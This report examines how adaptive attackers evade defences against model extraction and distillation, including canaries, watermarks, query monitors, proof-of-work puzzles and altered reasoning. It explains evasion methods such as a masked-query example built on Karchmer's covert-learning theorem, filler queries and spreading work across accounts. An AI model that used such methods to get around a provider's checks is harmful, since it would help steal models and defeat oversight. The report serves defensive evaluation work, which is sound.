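Most attackers in the tests so far did nothing to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses how a detector works and changes their behaviour to get past it. How well this works depends on what the attacker knows and how much they can spend.

### What an attacker can know and spend

An attacker who knows only that a detector exists may slow down, use more accounts or distrust a password that is easy to find. If they also know the method, they can build their own version and test which behaviour goes undetected. If they know the detector's secret, such as the watermark key or the list of canary strings, they can avoid or remove the planted material directly.

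Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows the detection method, because the code of any widely used detector will probably leak. They also say that an attacker can usually estimate what behavior counts as normal, since the same software behaves similarly on different machines. An AI provider runs its detectors on its own servers, which makes a leak less likely. But researchers have published PRADA and the MMD test in full, and WildChat gives anyone a large sample of ordinary requests. A distiller with a thousand accounts can also learn about the detector by comparing the accounts that the provider banned with those that it didn't.

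Libon and colleagues describe an attacker's means by the query budget, the data budget and an "interface profile". The profile lists the inputs the user controls, what the provider does to an answer before sending it, and what the user gets back. For example, some services, such as DeepSeek, let users write the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues set no limit on work done on the attacker's own computers, because the provider can't limit it. An attacker who has to avoid detection also needs accounts and time.

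### What has to stay secret

| Detector | What has to stay secret | What an attacker can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | The list of strings | Keep them out of the answers |
| Honey records | Which records are fake | Ignore them, or use them to cause false alarms |
| Watermark | The key | Remove the mark, or add it to text that others will train on |
| DAWN's wrong answers | The key | Recognise and discard the wrong answers |
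| Query-pattern detector | Ideally nothing, though a hidden threshold helps | Test a batch of queries before sending it |
| Links between accounts | Which details the provider compares | Vary those details |
| Decoy weight file | Which file is fake | Leave it alone |
| Limit on outgoing data | Nothing | Plan around it, but not exceed it |

Some of these secrets are much easier to replace than others. A provider can change a threshold in minutes. It can also change a watermark key quickly, but answers already sent out keep the old mark, and anyone with the old key can still forge that mark. Canary strings that a model has memorised stay in its weights until the provider retrains it.

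A leaked watermark key can help an attacker escape detection, and it can also make an innocent developer look guilty. Someone with the key could publish marked text and wait for the developer to train on it. A provider that wants to use a watermark as evidence therefore has to show that the key stayed secret for the whole period in question.

### The argument that extraction can look ordinary

The pessimistic argument about query monitoring has three premises:

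1. Someone can extract what they want with queries that look like ordinary customers' queries.
2. A detector that sees only queries has to treat two customers alike if their queries look alike.
3. A provider can't turn away its ordinary customers.

If all of these premises are true, the provider has to serve the extractor as well. The last two are hard to dispute, and Khilar's limit on the detection rate quantifies them. The argument therefore depends on whether ordinary-looking queries are useful enough to an attacker.

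How easily attackers can pass as ordinary customers depends on what they are trying to extract. Someone copying a medical chatbot wants answers to medical questions, as its customers do. But someone calculating a model's last layer has to repeat one prompt thousands of times with different settings, which few customers would do.

A defender could still hope that attackers learn too little from ordinary queries. For some kinds of model, a few carefully chosen queries reveal far more than many random ones. If a detector could force everyone to send random-looking queries, an attacker would have to choose between getting caught and learning almost nothing.

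### Karchmer's theorem

Karchmer examines this hope in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence analyses the distribution of a client's queries to detect extraction. It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and stops them from reverse engineering the model.

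The paper first shows how such a defence could provably work. Suppose a certain kind of model is computationally infeasible to learn from random examples. If a complete and sound defence limits every client to queries no more useful than random examples, no client can feasibly copy the model.

The main theorem is that no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can be sound for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, unless the subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption is false. Polynomial size means that the tree's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

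Learning Parity with Noise is the problem of finding a secret string of bits. A solver sees many random strings and is told, for each one, whether it has a 1 in an odd or even number of the places where the secret also has a 1, but some of these answers are wrong. Ordinary algebra would reveal the secret quickly if every answer were right, but no efficient method is known for handling the errors, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on this difficulty. The subexponential version assumes that the problem stays hard even for solvers with much more than polynomial time.

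### How covert learning works

The proof builds on an idea that *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) illustrates with a biologist whose laboratory is open to everyone. She wants to design experiments that teach her something but teach onlookers nothing useful. A model extractor is like the biologist, and the provider's query monitor is like an onlooker.

Suppose a model takes four bits and reports whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. The extractor wants the answer for the input 1000, but sending that query would look suspicious.

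1. The extractor sends two random queries, 0011 and 0101, and gets the answers 0 and 1.
2. Adding the two queries bit by bit, without carrying, gives 0110. For this kind of model the answers add up in the same way, so the answer for 0110 must be 1.
3. The extractor uses 0110 as a mask. Adding it to 1000 gives 1110, which is the query they send.
4. The model answers 0. That is the answer for 1000 plus the answer for the mask, so the answer for 1000 is 1.

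The monitor has seen 0011, 0101 and 1110 but never 1000. In such a small example, it could add up the three queries to find the one the extractor wanted. But if the strings are long, there are many random queries to combine, and the extractor flips a few bits in each mask, the monitor would have to solve Learning Parity with Noise to tell the masked queries from random ones. The flipped bits also make some of the recovered answers wrong. For decision trees, Canetti and Karchmer deal with this by combining the results of many queries.

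These attacks work without any knowledge of the detector, and the attacker can choose all the queries in advance, so keeping the detector's method secret doesn't help against them.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the case of language models

Masking works because adding bits together changes the answers in a predictable way. Nobody can add two English questions and get a third whose answer follows from the first two. Karchmer's paper extends the covert method to some less uniform inputs, but only for functions that depend on very few parts of the input, and only if each part varies independently of the others, whereas words in a sentence depend heavily on one another.

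Most distillers also don't need covert learning. According to Canetti and Karchmer, it is meaningful only where learning from random examples is hard and learning from chosen queries is feasible, but a student language model already improves a great deal from a few thousand ordinary mathematics questions. This makes the pessimistic argument more convincing for distillation, though the support comes from experiments, not the theorem.

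The definition of an observational defence is narrow too. It leaves out payment records, network addresses, canary strings, and restrictions that make a request fail no matter who sends it. For example, a provider that finds a campaign through a shared credit card isn't relying on the distribution of queries.

The theorem is also about whether efficient extraction is possible, and this kind of theory defines "efficient" broadly. An attack would count as efficient even if it needed the square of the number of queries used by the direct method. If the direct method takes 100,000 queries, the square is ten billion. A detector that forced an attacker to make ten billion queries instead of 100,000 would be extremely useful in practice, even though it would be unsound in the theorem's sense.

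### Raising the cost

This suggests a reply to the pessimistic argument. A detector can succeed without catching every attacker if avoiding it takes so much time or so many queries or accounts, or makes the copy so much worse, that the attacker gives up or gets much less.

Suppose a distiller wants a million answers at one cent each, and a new account costs $5. If each account lasts for 10,000 answers, the distiller needs 100 accounts and pays $10,500. If the provider bans each account after 70 answers, about two hours' work at the pace of Alibaba's busiest day, the distiller needs around 14,300 accounts and pays about $81,000. This nearly eightfold increase may make an individual give up, but $81,000 is little to a company that would otherwise have to produce equally good training data itself.

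A provider can also directly increase the computation that extraction requires. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make users solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The user must find a string of characters that, when added to a given text, produces a hash starting with *k* zero bits. This takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution by computing one hash.

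The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much a user's queries reveal about the model's training data. To estimate this, the defender trains up to 250 separate models on parts of that data and has them vote on each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals about particular parts of the data. The system adds up the estimated leakage for each user and compares it with the total expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

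The table gives some of their results for a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories and is right 95.6% of the time.

| Who sends the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with photographs of other things | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
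| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with on-topic photographs (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles slow down the attacker who uses unrelated photographs by a factor of about 160. But the attack in the last row, which produces the best copy, takes only 24% longer than it does without puzzles, about the same increase as for an ordinary user. It uses MixMatch, a training method that also learns from photographs without labels, so the attacker needs a good supply of relevant images. Dziedzic and colleagues note that an attacker may be unable to collect them. For a general chatbot, relevant text is much easier to collect.

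Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the puzzles. One favored queries expected to trigger easier puzzles, and in most cases ended up with a less accurate copy. Another knew exactly how hard each query's puzzle would be but gained nothing, because on-topic images all triggered puzzles of about the same difficulty. An attacker with several accounts could start each one with no query history. To prevent this, the researchers suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, but they left testing this to later work.

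The 160-fold increase also started from a very low figure. Even with the puzzles, the slow attack finished within a working day on one machine. The proportional increase matters less than whether the attack ends up costing more than the copy is worth to the attacker.

### What happened to intrusion detectors

Researchers in ordinary computer security have tested detectors against adaptive attackers for much longer. Wagner and Soto studied detectors that watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. While the computer is free of attacks, each detector records every sequence of six calls that a program makes. Later it counts sequences it has never seen. An intruder who takes over a mail program and uses it to open a connection and start a new program is likely to produce several new sequences.

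Wagner and Soto call their evasion a mimicry attack. The attacker looks for a series of system calls that the detector would accept as normal and that still contains the harmful actions in the right order. The attacker can fill the gaps between those actions with harmless calls, and nearly every kind of system call can serve as filler. Wagner and Soto used this approach to change an existing attack program so that it worked without triggering a detector called pH.

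Most of these detectors also ignored the details of a call, so they could not distinguish opening a harmless library file from opening the file that holds the passwords. A query detector that compares only the topics of prompts has a similar weakness.

Twenty years later, Goyal, Han and colleagues repeated the exercise with five newer detectors in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*. These detectors analyse provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections affected one another over time, so they use far more context than six consecutive calls. With more than 100 sample attacks, the researchers evaded every detector every time without changing what the attacks did. Running several of the detectors together didn't stop them.

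The comparison also shows how much attackers gain from knowing a detector's method. Goyal and colleagues built their evasions by studying how each detector simplifies the graph. When they used a general-purpose search program that learns by trial and error, it found no evasions in seven days, even against one of the simpler detectors. Security researchers have since designed detectors, such as *MirGuard* (2025), to resist such manipulation.

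The 100% success rate is weaker evidence about attacks on AI services, because a distiller pays for every query, while an intruder who controls a program can add harmless actions with almost no effort. To reduce extraction to 5% of an account's traffic, a distiller has to send 19 ordinary queries for each useful one, and the MMD test still flagged 59% of windows with that share. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the queries that a distiller could send without standing out also produced worse copies of the model.

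Filler can be cheaper than this, however. A proxy network's other customers supply it and pay for it themselves. The answers to filler questions may also be useful, since a developer who wants a broadly capable student model can train on them. Filler costs the most for an attacker who wants one narrow skill and has no customers.

### Recognising planted material

An attacker who suspects planted material can look for it, but this helps only if they find it before the alarm goes off. A canary alarm goes off when the model writes the string, so an attacker who recognises the string afterwards is too late. A honey record sets off an alarm only when someone uses it, so the attacker has time to check it first. Marks and altered answers can work only after the distiller trains on them, so the distiller may have weeks to find and remove them.

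Someone who collects data can remove repeated canaries by deduplicating the data, but a provider can add canaries to its own training data after deduplication.

An attacker can also compare models from different companies. If only one model produces details about a drug, the drug may be a planted fake. But a genuine confidential record would also appear in only one model, so an attacker who discards everything unique to one model would lose the most valuable material along with the decoys. The comparison is therefore better at exposing false public facts than fake private records.

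Quality checks like those distillers already run could catch altered answers. If the provider alters answers only for suspicious accounts, a distiller who detects the changes also learns which accounts are under suspicion and can work out what gave them away.

### Making altered reasoning harder to notice

The best-known method of alteration is antidistillation sampling, introduced in 2025. It uses a small stand-in student model to estimate which words would make a student trained on them perform worse, and makes the teacher more likely to choose those words. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that the resulting text is often easy to recognise. An altered piece of reasoning contained about 600 repeated tokens on average, and about 59% of it had no meaningful content.

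Their own method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), deletes a few sentences after the teacher has finished. It targets sentences that strongly influence the reasoning that follows. To find them, it measures attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text, and scores each sentence by how much attention it receives from much later sentences. It first removes sentences that express doubt, make a plan or check a result, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The calculations mostly stay, and the final answer doesn't change.

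Hartman and colleagues compared the two methods on competition mathematics problems. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and the table gives it relative to the unaltered reasoning. The rating is another model's score for coherence, fluency and completeness.

| Version of the reasoning | Relative perplexity | Rating | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 4.62 | 54.7% |
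| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 1.02 | 4.44 | 53.8% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 1.02 | 2.97 | 40.2% |
| TARS, up to 5 sentences deleted | 1.24 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
| TARS, up to 30 sentences deleted | 2.75 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

TARS kept the text closer in meaning to the original and didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy. But its perplexity was higher at every setting, and with 30 deletions the judge rated its text below text from even the strongest antidistillation sampling. TARS is therefore hard to notice only when it deletes little, but it has to delete more to harm the student. A distiller who has only the altered version can't calculate the relative perplexity, but could make a rough comparison with reasoning from a similar model.

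Hartman and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how detectable the deletions are. The limit grows in proportion to the number of deleted sentences, assuming each token the model writes depends on only a fixed number of earlier tokens. They also tested a distiller who asks each question several times and keeps the longest answer. This tactic improved students trained on antidistillation sampling but not those trained on TARS.

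TARS would also make a model's reasoning less useful to customers who read it to decide whether to trust the model, because the first sentences it removes are those in which the model expresses doubt or corrects itself.

### Less data, equally good copies

Anthropic judged its October measures by how many reasoning tokens distillers still obtained. A distiller can make better use of the tokens it still gets, so its copy of the model may not be noticeably worse even after a 90% fall in that number.

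Libon and colleagues show this with antidistillation sampling. Its developers had tested it against a student that trained on one answer per question, as the teacher wrote it. A setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowered the student's by about 40%. At the stronger settings, the student did worse than if it had not trained on the answers.

Libon and colleagues first deleted the repetitive passages, which requires no further queries and no knowledge of the defence. Students then improved on their starting point at every tested setting that kept the teacher reasonably useful. Next, the researchers let the attacker repeat some questions. At the three mildest settings, making twice as many queries as there were questions almost completely undid the damage. At those settings, a distiller forced to cut back from four queries per question to two would lose half the data but very little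 of the benefit. Letting the attacker supply the beginning of each answer raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points.

A provider might reply that it can limit repeated questions. Libon and colleagues point out that an altered service also makes honest customers ask again. They propose a "matched-utility budget", which gives the attacker as many queries as a customer would need to get correct answers:

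queries allowed = number of questions × average tries until the answer is correct

If customers need 1.5 tries on average, a distiller with 5,231 questions can send about 7,850 queries at the same rate. At the stronger settings, this was enough for almost complete recovery. The provider has to accept more repetition from everyone as a defence degrades the answers further.

Attackers can also weaken a defence by training the student further. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that a defence can look effective immediately after distillation but lose its effect once the student goes through reinforcement learning. Only very heavy alteration still helped after that, and it also ruined the teacher's own answers. The student models were small, but the companies accused of distillation already use reinforcement learning,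 so a test that leaves it out probably overstates the protection.

The amount of data still matters, since a distiller needs some to train a copy. But counting the tokens taken can't replace testing the copy.

### What a fair test has to include

A fair test starts with a description of the attacker, including their knowledge, accounts, queries and interface. The attacker should know everything about the defence, including the method, except any secret the defender intends to keep. If the defence relies on such a secret, testers should repeat the test with the secret leaked to measure how much protection remains. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the attacker's budgets on what a real attacker could afford compared with their next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than on the size of a convenient dataset.

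In a test, the defender should finalize the detector and its threshold first, and the attacker should then have time to adapt. In many published tests the attack came first, so the detector's designers knew what they had to catch. The attacker should also see whatever a real attacker would, such as bans and error messages, because these show which attempts worked.

Tests against attackers who know about the detector should also include innocent customers. A detection rate means little without a false positive rate measured at the same threshold on realistic traffic, including customers whose usage resembles an extraction campaign.

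An evaluation should measure the quality of what the attacker obtains before the detector stops the attack. For distillation, evaluators should clean the answers collected by then, train a student model on them, including with reinforcement learning, and measure how good the student is. For training-data extraction, they should count the memorised passages recovered by then.

Finally, the test should report the cheapest successful attack, since a sensible attacker will choose it. For any target quality *q*, the protection is

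protection at *q* = lowest cost of reaching *q* with the defence / lowest cost without it

This changes the conclusion from the proof-of-work results above. The defence makes one attack about 160 times slower. But an attacker who has on-topic photographs and wants a copy with at least 64% accuracy would use MixMatch with or without the puzzles, so the puzzles slow that attacker by a factor of only 163/132, or about 1.2. An attacker without such photographs is slowed much more, and a fair report would give both figures.

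Even this ratio is only an upper limit on the protection, because someone may later find a more efficient attack. It also applies only to the interface the researchers tested, so a provider that adds a feature, such as letting users write the start of an answer, has to run the test again.
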